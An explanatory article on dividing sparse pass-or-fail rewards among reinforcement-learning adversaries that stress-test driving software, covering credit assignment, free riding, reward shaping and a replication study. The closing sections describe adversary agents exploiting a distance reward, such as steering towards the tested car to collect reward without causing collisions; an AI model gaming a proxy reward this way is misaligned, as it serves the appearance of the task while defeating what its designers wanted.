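# Learning from failure alone: dividing a sparse adversarial reward among adversaries and their actions

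## What do the adversaries control, and what are they told?

Adversarial testing searches for faults in an automated system, such as the software that drives a car, by placing it in a simulation with opponents that learn to make it fail. Engineers use it when real-world trials would be dangerous or when waiting for a failure to happen by chance would take too long. The opponents learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In many of these tests, the reward comes once per run and records only whether the tested system failed. A person or an algorithm then has to work out which opponents deserve the reward, and for which of their actions, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

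### Who acts, and on what

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the general set-up, in which an adversary disturbs a system's environment to make the system violate a safety property. The system stays fixed, so the adversary can affect it only through these disturbances. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives sensor noise, bad weather and the behaviour of other road users as examples. The system is a "black box" in that the tester can run and observe it but either cannot see its internal workings or cannot usefully reason about them. Formal verification, which proves properties of a mathematical model of the system, gives stronger guarantees where it is feasible, but it is difficult to apply to large systems. Black-box testing works on any system that runs in a simulator, but a search that finds no failures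 does not prove that the system is safe.

How much the adversary controls varies considerably between tests. In one example from *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), a car approaches a crosswalk from 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, and the adversary moves the pedestrian and adds errors to the car's sensor readings. In another, the tested system is collision-avoidance software for aircraft, and the adversary chooses only the seeds that start the simulator's random number generators. These seeds determine everything random in the encounter.

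*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses a more typical arrangement for surrounding traffic, the main concern here. It puts one adversarial car on a simulated two-lane highway with the tested car. At each step the adversary picks one of five manoeuvres: move to the left lane, move to the right lane, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before. It observes only the positions and velocities of the two cars, so it can't see what the tested car intends. An episode, meaning one complete run from the starting positions, lasts at most 40 steps and stops early if the cars collide.

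### Why the answer is often only yes or no

Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of the specification that the testers wrote down. For the crosswalk, this is a collision between car and pedestrian, and for the aircraft it is a near mid-air collision, which Koren and colleagues define as two planes passing within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. These rules concern the tested system and its surroundings together, since "do not hit pedestrians" has no meaning without a pedestrian. They are also naturally binary.

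In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019), the adversaries learn at the end of each episode whether the tested car failed, and their reward for this is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. A running score of how well the car is doing would give them more information, but one is often unavailable. Much practical software follows hand-written rules ("if the signal is red, then stop") and does not use a reward. Testers can invent a score for it, but Wachi considers it difficult to define one precisely.

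Packaging and secrecy further limit what adversaries are told. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, received the aircraft software as a compiled binary that kept its internal state hidden between calls. According to the Stanford post, testing through random seeds alone may suit organisations that do not want to reveal how their system works.

Some adversaries are told more than whether the run failed, though. The simulator used by Lee and colleagues also returned the miss distance, a measure of how close a run came to failure, and the likelihood of each disturbance. The adversary in *Dynasto* gets a small reward at every step on which it is closer to the tested car than a computed safe distance, and 30 points at the end if the collision passes a plausibility test. A sensible distance is worth using where one exists, but it measures only proximity. When several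 cars are near the point of impact, it doesn't show which of them caused the collision.

### From one adversary to several

Some early work in this area came from aviation. Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing, a method they trace to a 2015 paper, to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. The method treats the search for failures as a reinforcement learning problem in which a single learner chooses all the disturbances, even when three aircraft share the airspace. The reward therefore doesn't need to be divided among adversaries, but it is still necessary to find out which of the learner's many choices mattered.

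Wachi's 2019 method, FAILMAKER-ADVRL, instead made each surrounding car a separate learner. This created a second difficulty. Wachi notes that when the tested car fails, it is not always clear which of the other cars caused the failure.

Training several adversaries together is still the less common choice. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature with 21 practitioners at one car company, who had named testing end-to-end driving systems (a single learned model in place of separate modules) as one of their two most pressing concerns. They narrowed 1,389 papers to 16 on how to test such systems, all of which generate critical scenarios. Eight use constrained search and four use reinforcement learning. Of those four, only MARL-OT coordinates several surrounding vehicles through multi-agent learning. These counts describe research that practitioners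 might adopt, and the researchers complain that academic methods are often not tried in industry. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines virtual and physical testing. An algorithm in the cloud picks some of the background vehicles and makes them overtake aggressively, straddle lanes or brake without warning. Reinforcement learning is one of the ways to generate this behaviour.

### Three adversaries, one hundred steps

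Suppose a tested car shares a road with three adversaries, A, B and C. The episode lasts 100 steps, and at the end the simulator reports one collision involving the tested car. If each adversary picks one of five manoeuvres per step, as in *Dynasto*, the three have made 300 choices between them and received one bit of feedback.

The *state* is the whole situation at one step, here the positions and speeds of all four cars. An adversary's *observation* is what it sees of the state, which may be only part of it. An *action* is what the adversary does at that step. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observation into a probability for each available action, and learning means changing that rule.

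A *Markov game* is the usual mathematical model for several agents learning at once. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what comes next. The next state depends on the actions all the agents take at the same moment, and three adversaries with five manoeuvres each have 5³ = 125 possible combinations per step. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes a further difficulty. Adversaries B and C are changing their policies while A learns, so the same action by A in the same state can have different results later. In Wachi's version of the game, the tested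 car also acts at each step, but it follows a fixed rule and receives no reward.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. In the example every reward is zero except the last, so the sum reduces to $G_t = \gamma^{100-t}\, r_{100}$. With $\gamma = 1$, all 300 choices have a return of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a choice at the first step has a return of about 0.37 and a choice at the last step has 1. This difference depends only on how close each choice was to the end, not on whether it helped cause the crash.

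Learners need a better guide than that, and many use a *critic*, a learned estimate of the return still to come. A critic may estimate $v(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, or $q(s,a)$, the expected return if the adversary takes action $a$ in that state and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of an action, $q(s,a) - v(s)$, is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average. When the only reward is 1 for a failure and there is no discounting, the expected return is the probability that the episode will end in failure. If a failure has a 20 per cent chance from the present state, and a 50 per cent chance once A brakes, then braking has an advantage of 0.3. Actor-critic algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Some of them train a centralised critic, which takes as input the observations and actions of all the agents. Wachi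 includes the tested car in his, reasoning that the people running the test are developing its rules anyway.

A *replay buffer* stores past experience. Each entry records a state, the actions taken in it, the rewards and the state that followed. The learner samples these entries to train on them again.

### Which adversary, and which moment

*Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) uses the established names for the two parts of credit assignment. *Temporal* credit assignment links a delayed reward to the actions that led to it, and *structural* credit assignment attributes an outcome to particular agents or components.

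The temporal half of the problem is the older one. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace it to Marvin Minsky in 1961. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game and the winner can hardly attribute the win to the final move. Pignatelli and colleagues also describe a toy problem in which an agent makes a series of choices, but the first one alone determines whether it gets the reward. Every later action on the successful path is optimal, in the sense that no alternative would have done better, yet none of them contributed to the reward. An agent can therefore have a good policy without a correct account of which actions mattered.

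To illustrate the structural half of credit assignment, Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources on a grid and share one reward. The first agent sees a resource and walks away from it just as the second picks up another. The shared reward is positive, so it reinforces the first agent's tendency to walk away. Saleh Abadi and Soh consider credit assignment hardest in cooperative settings like this, because a shared reward makes the structural and temporal halves hard to separate. Adversaries that all earn a reward for the same collision face this problem too, since they are a team even though they are hostile to the tested car. Some methods, including the one in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), assign credit across both agents and moments.

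Now suppose that the collision in the example came about in one of two ways.

In **case 1** the crash needs both A and B. At step 40, say, B draws level with the tested car and stays there, blocking the neighbouring lane. At step 95 A, driving in front, brakes hard. The tested car cannot stop in time and would have changed lanes to avoid A, but B is in the way. It hits A at step 100.

In **case 2**, A brakes sharply at step 95, and B cuts closely into the same gap at the same step. The tested car could not have escaped either action, whatever the other adversary did. In both cases, C drives far behind and does not affect the outcome.

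If the testers could rerun the episode with any selection of the adversaries, and the remaining cars behaved as before, they would see the following.

| Adversaries present | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no collision | no collision |
| A only | no collision | collision |
| B only | no collision | collision |
| C only | no collision | no collision |
| A and B | collision | collision |
| A and C | no collision | collision |
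| B and C | no collision | collision |
| A, B and C | collision | collision |

The original test supplies only the bottom row, which is the same in both columns. Under a shared reward, C receives the same amount as A and B. B also receives as much for its action at step 70, long after the lane was blocked, as for drawing level at step 40.

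## Why does a pass-or-fail signal teach so little?

The example of adversaries A, B and C began with a collision, but most test runs do not end in one. A driving system ready for this kind of test already handles ordinary traffic, so adversaries that have not yet learned anything will rarely make it fail. Their training therefore starts with long stretches in which the terminal signal is always 0.

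### Failures are rare

If the tested car fails in 1 run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A car that fails three times as often would still complete 1,000 runs without a failure about 5 per cent of the time, so that result doesn't rule out a worse car.

*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the relative standard error of a failure rate $p$ that a tester estimates from $N$ independent runs:

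$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

With 10,000 runs and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the tester expects ten failures and a relative error of about 32 per cent in the estimated rate. Reducing that error to 1 per cent takes ten million runs, the figure *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) also gives for this failure rate. In one experiment from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), 100,000 direct samples of a simulated system gave a failure rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about 41 failures. A guided search on the same system found failures in about 9 per cent of its samples.

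Similar arithmetic applies to what adversaries learn, even though they don't need a precise estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a fraction $p$ of runs end in failure, and an adversary's update is zero on all the others. If its updates over the failing runs have mean $m$ and mean square $v$, then over all runs the mean is $pm$ and the variance is roughly $pv$. The squared mean divided by the variance, a measure of signal against noise, is about $p\,m^2/v$. So if failures become ten times rarer, the adversary needs about ten times as many runs to be equally sure which way to change.

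Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, made the stronger claim that ordinary driving adds noise to the updates and, on average, no signal. They proved that leaving it out cuts the variance by a factor of at least $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of safety-critical events. If one event in a million is critical, that factor is at least a million. The proof assumes that the size of an update does not depend on whether the event was critical, which they find plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still random. The assumption fails for an adversary whose update is exactly zero in every ordinary run, and leaving those runs out then removes no noise. It is more realistic for an adversary with a learned critic, whose errors affect the updates in every run.

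### Groups in which every run agrees

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a critic. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and some versions divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. For an adversary, the task would be a starting scene, and an attempt would succeed when the tested car fails. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage before any division is 0.875, and each of the other seven gets −0.125. If none succeeds, every advantage is 0 and the adversary learns nothing from the group.

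*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such an empty group as $(1-p)^K$ for $K$ independent attempts. The table applies this formula to adversarial tests.

| Failure rate of the tested car | No failure in 8 runs | No failure in 16 runs | No failure in 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

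At a failure rate of 1 in 100, about one in thirteen groups of eight runs contains a failure, so the tester simulates roughly 100 runs for each useful group. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the groups without a failure and draws new ones to fill the batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that DAPO does this only after the runs have finished, so the tester has already used the compute to simulate them.

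The groups that do contain a failure give a weak signal. At low success rates, the gradient depends on the one or two attempts that succeeded, according to *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026). *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the gradient's size scales with the standard deviation of the reward. For a 0-or-1 reward with success rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 1 in 2, 0.1 at 1 in 100 and 0.03 at 1 in 1,000.

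*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that language models had lower relative test scores at checkpoints where they failed every attempt on a larger share of the problems (r = −0.86). This correlation doesn't establish that the problems with only failed attempts caused the low scores, because a weaker model would both fail more problems outright and score worse.

Runs with the same outcome can still differ in ways that matter. *TRCA* (2026), which concerns language-model agents on long tasks, makes this point about groups in which every attempt fails. In driving, the tested car may stop just short of A in one run and have no car near it in another, yet both runs score 0. A critic doesn't help at this stage, because a critic trained only on zeros predicts zero everywhere, so no action has an advantage over any other.

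### One outcome for 300 choices

When a failure does occur, the adversaries have to judge 300 choices from that one result. A pass-or-fail signal carries at most one bit per run, and that much only if failure and success are equally likely. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the average run yields about 0.011 bits.

A policy-gradient method turns the outcome into an update in the following way. For adversary $i$, whose policy $\pi^i$ has parameters $\theta^i$, the simplest estimator is

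$$g^i = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)$$

where $R$ is the terminal signal and $o^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the adversary's observation and action at step $t$. Each term in the sum is the change in the parameters that would make the chosen action more likely. The same $R$ multiplies all 100 terms for A, all 100 for B and all 100 for C. The estimator is still correct on average. Actions that help to cause collisions turn up more often in failing runs than the policy alone would produce them, and over enough runs the pushes towards irrelevant actions cancel out. With few failures, they don't have time to.

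The other adversaries slow this down further. In case 1, suppose that at step 95, as A brakes, B is equally likely to stay level with the tested car or drop back. If B stays, the car crashes, and if B drops back, the car changes lanes and escapes. A does the same thing each time, yet its reward is 1 in half the runs and 0 in the rest. A needs to learn that braking here leads to a crash half the time, but the reward from any single run is 0.5 too high or too low. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that learning agents generally struggle to distinguish their teammates' exploration from chance events in the environment.

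Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, put a bound on this extra noise. They compared two estimators for the same agent. The first uses a joint critic, which gives the value of everyone's actions together. The second uses a critic for the agent's own action, with the others' choices averaged out. If both critics are exact, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[g^i_{\text{joint}}] - \mathrm{Var}[g^i_{\text{own}}] \;\le\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon L_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

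Here $n$ is the number of agents, $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any agent's action can have, $L_i$ is the largest size of the log-probability gradient for agent $i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound grows linearly with the number of other agents, so going from three adversaries to eleven multiplies it by five. An adversary that learns from the raw outcome, without a critic, is also affected by all the randomness later in the run.

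This is an upper bound, so the real gap could be much smaller. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a lower bound for a related comparison. Under certain conditions, an estimator that leaves out the agents irrelevant to agent $i$ has strictly lower variance than one that includes all agents. In the example, that estimator would leave C out when calculating A's update.

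Kuba and colleagues also showed that $n$ drops out of the bound when the average value of an agent's alternative actions is subtracted, as in the COMA algorithm. This subtraction depends on a critic that can tell those actions apart. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, argue that such methods typically assume denser feedback and struggle when rewards are sparse or delayed.

### Free riding

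C plays no part in the collision, but under a shared reward each failing run makes C's actions more likely too. These changes cancel out over many failures but not over ten, so C drifts towards what it happened to be doing in those runs, which was staying out of the way.

A shared reward can also teach an adversary to stop exploring, and this second mechanism does not depend on chance. Suppose A and B have learned to trap the tested car, and C tries driving closer. The car detects the extra traffic and slows down early, so the trap fails and all three adversaries get 0. C learns, correctly, that the team does better when C stays back. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as the lazy-agent problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and a second may then stop exploring to avoid hurting the first one's performance. The team may then never find a different failure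 that needs C.

Ayvaz, Cheng and Shen (2023), in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that laziness is a significant obstacle when driving adversaries share one reward, because agents that perform badly collect rewards for what others do. If each adversary were instead rewarded only when the front of the tested car hit it, A would get the whole reward in case 1 and B would get nothing, even though the crash could not have happened without B.

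Free riding becomes more attractive when helping requires a sacrifice. Wachi's adversaries, for example, also have a personal reward for reaching their own destinations safely, and they lose it if they try to ram the tested car. C can keep its personal reward and still receive the shared one. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) analyses games of this form, in which two players share a reward but each player's effort reduces only its own payoff. One such game has three equilibria, and in two of them one player leaves the work to the other. The paper also reports that free-riding equilibria are "ubiquitous across many" multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports the same problem in teams of language-model agents.

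A shared reward doesn't always lead to free riding. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains all its language-model agents on one collective advantage, with no individual credit, and cites studies from 2020 and 2022 to defend this. In those studies, agents trained on the team reward alone matched methods with elaborate credit assignment on benchmarks from the video game StarCraft. Those agents shared one set of policy parameters, which probably matters a good deal. If A, B and C all run the same network, C cannot remain untrained while A improves, although the network could still learn to do nothing when it is in C's position. The StarCraft results are weaker evidence about separate adversaries that see one failure in 1,000 runs.

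### Stored experience is mostly uneventful

A replay buffer of one million steps holds 10,000 runs of 100 steps each. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten of those runs end in failure, so only ten of the million steps contain a reward. If the learner draws 256 steps at random for each update, about one update in 390 includes a step with a reward. Wachi calls this imbalance one of the main obstacles for adversaries, and his method stores failing runs in a separate buffer so the learner can sample them more often.

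Training on the failures alone would be a mistake. Liu and Feng argue that the useful data for training a car include near misses as well as crashes, because the learner has to see what separates the two. The same should hold for an adversary: to learn when to brake, A needs runs in which it braked a moment too early and the tested car avoided a crash. Liu and Feng also note that much of a run that ends in a crash may be uninformative, since nothing critical happens until an adversarial manoeuvre begins.

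### Is sparsity itself the obstacle?

It is common to blame all of this on sparse rewards. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simple reason to doubt it. Add a constant to the reward at every step. The reward is no longer sparse, but the agent is no better informed about which actions to take. (With adversaries it could even do harm. If a collision ends the run early, a constant bonus per step pays them to avoid collisions.)

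What is lacking, on their account, is information about the return in the choice of action:

$$I(\text{action};\text{return}\mid\text{state}) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{return}\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\text{return}\mid s)\big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average is over the states and actions that the policy produces. If the chance of failure in some state is 20 per cent and rises to 50 per cent once A brakes, the divergence for braking is about 0.32 bits. The divergence is zero for anything C does. Arumugam and colleagues call a problem information-sparse when this average is close to zero for every policy the learner might start with.

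*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) tests the idea that denser rewards make a task easier. In a small maze, 3 of 101 possible transitions earned a reward. Disabling up to four of the unrewarded transitions slightly raised the share that earned a reward, yet random exploration reached the goal less often. The maze was constructed as a counterexample, so the result shows only that reward density can be a misleading measure of difficulty.

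Molinghen and Lenaerts' second experiment is closer to B's situation. Agents on a grid must block laser beams so that their teammates can pass, and they normally get no reward for crossing a beam, much as B gets none at step 40 for blocking the lane. Adding a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam helped the agents learn a good policy much faster. Delaying that reward by up to four steps made the results steadily worse, although its density stayed the same. Pignatelli and colleagues also distinguish delay from sparsity, since actions can affect outcomes frequently but late.

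A pass-or-fail signal can teach little because of two different problems. One is an exploration problem, in which the adversaries have never caused a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) reports this problem in a crosswalk test like the one described earlier. Without a distance score to guide them, tree search and deep reinforcement learning found no collisions in the harder scenarios, which lasted 50 and 100 steps, but the search algorithm Go-Explore did. The adversary also received a penalty at each step for unlikely actions, which may have steered it away from failures, since a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely events. No rule for dividing rewards could have helped tree search or deep reinforcement learning in these scenarios, because neither found a failure that would have produced a reward to divide.

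In a credit problem, the learner has recorded failures but misjudges what caused them. Ten collisions in 10,000 runs are enough to start testing whether C mattered, and rerunning those ten without C would settle it sooner than waiting for thousands more. Further exploration would add collisions, but the learner would still reward C for each one.

Poor credit assignment and poor exploration can make each other worse. Poor credit assignment can produce free riders, which stop exploring, so new failures become harder to find. Some credit methods also depend on exploration having already worked. Molinghen and Lenaerts considered methods that identify important steps by comparing successful runs with unsuccessful ones, but ruled them out for the laser task because the algorithms they tested had produced no successful runs.

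## How can testers find the first failures?

If ordinary exploration never produces a failure, testers have to help the adversary reach one. Most ways of doing this also change which failures the adversary tends to find or how often failures seem to occur.

### The reward in adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues used on aircraft software, searches for the most likely run that ends in a failure. It needs a model of how the surroundings normally behave, which assigns a probability $P(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ the adversary could take in state $s$. Papers on the method are inconsistent about plus and minus signs. With every penalty written as a negative number, the reward at step $t$ is

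$$R_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the tested system has failed} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run has reached its last step without a failure} \\ \log P(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a large penalty, $d$ is the miss distance at the end of the run, and $\beta$ is the weight on that distance. The distance term is optional. For a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, Koren and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 100,000 and $\beta$ to 10,000, so the adversary's penalty falls by 10,000 for each metre closer the pedestrian is to the car at the end of the run.

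The third line penalizes unlikely actions. The logarithm of a probability is zero for an event that is certain and falls as the event becomes less likely. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total over a failing run is the log-probability of everything the adversary did. Some actions, such as a pedestrian's acceleration combined with several kinds of sensor error, have no simple probability. For these, the penalty Koren and Kochenderfer use is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action is from the average one relative to how much actions normally vary.

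Without the likelihood term, an adversary could cause failures that have little to do with the tested system. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. The probability of the most likely failure is also an upper limit for any single failing run, but the total failure rate can be much higher if there are many ways to fail.

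### When likely behaviour leads away from failure

The penalty $\alpha$ has to be large enough that an unlikely run with a failure still scores higher than a likely run without a failure. Suppose an ordinary driver carries on as before at 96 per cent of steps and chooses each of the other four manoeuvres at 1 per cent. The run lasts 100 steps, and the tested car fails only if the adversary makes five particular unusual manoeuvres.

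| What the adversary does | Outcome | Log-probability | Total with α = 10 | Total with α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unusual manoeuvres | no failure | −4.1 | −14.1 | −104.1 |
| Three of the five | no failure | −17.8 | −27.8 | −117.8 |
| All five | failure | −26.9 | −26.9 | −26.9 |

With $\alpha = 10$, the best policy is to drive normally and never cause a failure, but with $\alpha = 100$, the failure is by far the best result, as the testers intended.

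However, an adversary that has not yet found the failure has only experienced runs like those in the first two rows. In both columns, a run with three unusual manoeuvres scores 13.7 points less than a run with none, so the adversary learns to drive normally and moves further from the failure. Raising $\alpha$ doesn't help, because it lowers the scores in both rows by the same amount. This is why Koren and Kochenderfer warn about the per-step penalty.

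The miss distance can correct this if partial progress brings the cars closer together. If the three manoeuvres reduce the miss distance by two metres, any $\beta$ above about 7 points per metre makes them worthwhile. The distance term doesn't help when the manoeuvres bring the cars no closer, as when B blocks a lane long before A brakes.

The miss distance applies only to runs that did not fail, so it cannot change the ranking of failures the adversary has found. It can still affect which failure the adversary finds first, and Koren and colleagues note that the method can settle on a local optimum. They also allow an optional heuristic at each step, which counts in failing runs too. Suppose it adds 1 point for each step spent within 10 metres of the tested car. A failure with five more such steps then outranks one that is up to 148 times as likely ($e^5 \approx 148$), so the search no longer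 returns the most likely failure.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this leaves the best policy unchanged. The tester first chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives each state a number, such as a guess at how close that state is to a failure. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

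$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a run from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, the potential of each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the tester sets the potential to 0 wherever a run can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The adversary cannot influence its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking does not change.

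Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A tester who makes such a change needs to know more about the environment to rule this out. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to such changes.

A raw distance reward can teach an adversary to tailgate the tested car instead of causing a failure. Suppose the adversary receives $1/d$ at each step, where $d$ is its distance from the tested car in metres, plus 1 for a collision. It collects 50 points if it follows the car at 2 metres for 100 steps without causing a failure, but only 6 if it rams the car after ten steps at that distance.

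The same distance works better as a potential. With $\Phi = 1/d$, no discounting and a start 20 metres away, moving from 20 to 10 metres earns 0.05 points, and moving back loses the same amount. Staying at 2 metres earns nothing. By the end of either run, the extra rewards add up to −0.05, so the runs' totals differ only by the collision reward. The condition that $\Phi$ is 0 at the end matters because otherwise a run that ends in a near miss would keep the reward it earned for getting close.

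Shaping gives the learner a starting guess. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but starts with the potential built into its value estimates. A good guess speeds up learning, but a bad one can delay it for longer than the testers can wait, even though the best policy has not changed.

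The theorem assumes a single learner in an environment with fixed rules. That assumption fails when adversaries learn together, because each one's changing behavior alters the environment for the others. Choosing a potential is also harder, since we can't tell which adversary is contributing from how close each one is to the tested car. Ayvaz and colleagues instead build their potential from a counterfactual comparison, described in a later section.

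### What a distance reward did in practice

Evidence on distance rewards comes from a replication of a well-known study of testing driving systems. In 2023 Haq and colleagues published MORLOT, a learning tester that controls the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather in CARLA, a driving simulator. It tested TransFuser, a neural network that then led CARLA's public ranking of driving systems. For most of the safety requirements, MORLOT received a reward of $1/d$ at each step, where $d$ was the distance from a violation, and 1,000,000 when a violation occurred. In the original experiments, MORLOT found more violations than random actions did.

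*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) found that this comparison had been unfair. An initially undocumented setting in the code determined how the simulator detected collisions. For MORLOT, a collision counted whenever the simulator's sensors registered one, but the random tester used the setting's default value, which ignored the sensors and counted a collision only when the measured distance reached zero. That distance often stayed just above zero. The researchers ran each tester 20 times for four hours on each of three routes and averaged the number of violations.

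| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When MORLOT and the random tester used the same collision detection, they found about the same number of violations, with no statistically significant difference in how many requirements they broke.

Giamattei and colleagues give two reasons for MORLOT's poor performance. It kept a table of values for every state it had visited, and each state consisted of 19 variables, most of them continuous, so it almost never visited the same state twice. It also chose its next target by picking the unbroken requirement with the highest current reward. Roadside objects such as traffic signs were often near the tested car, so the requirement not to hit them often had a high reward. MORLOT therefore spent much of its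 time trying to make the car hit these objects, but the car never hit one on any route.

The researchers then simplified the problem by keeping only the requirement not to hit the car in front. They also replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action and can treat similar states alike. The DQN tester caused about twice as many collisions as random actions on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route.

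The distance between the cars did not explain these results. On the left turn, the DQN tester brought the cars closer as training went on, yet it caused fewer collisions than the random tester. It had learned to steer the front car so that it moved back towards the tested car, which earned the distance reward but rarely ended in a crash. On the straight road, it caused more collisions without getting any closer on average. The right turn was the only case where collisions increased as the distance shrank.

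The random tester succeeded on the left turn partly by luck, because of the route's layout. Only 4 of the 17 available actions affected the front car's speed or steering, and random choices among them tended to cancel out, so the car drove nearly straight. It hit an obstacle directly ahead at the start of the bend and stopped with its tail in the lane, and the tested car then ran into the stopped car.

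These results don't quite match the tailgating example. The reward was 1,000,000 for a collision and at most 100 per step for closeness, so an adversary would need 10,000 steps at the maximum to collect as much reward by staying close. The best policy was probably to cause a collision, but the DQN tester did not find it in four hours because the distance reward arrived at every step and collisions were rare. Giamattei and colleagues did not test a distance-based potential, which might have had much the same effect early on. They suggest rewarding the estimated probability of a collision instead of closeness, because it accounts for the speeds and positions of all the vehicles.

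In 2024, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella's *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* tried to close the loophole by changing the reward for a single adversary car, which drove in front of the tested car on a simulated highway. The adversary earned $1/(1+d)$ while the gap was closing and lost points when the gap was growing or the two cars' speeds matched. It also earned points for driving well, to discourage crashes that the tested car could not avoid. It caused significantly more collisions than random actions did, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the distance term from that of the rest of the reward.

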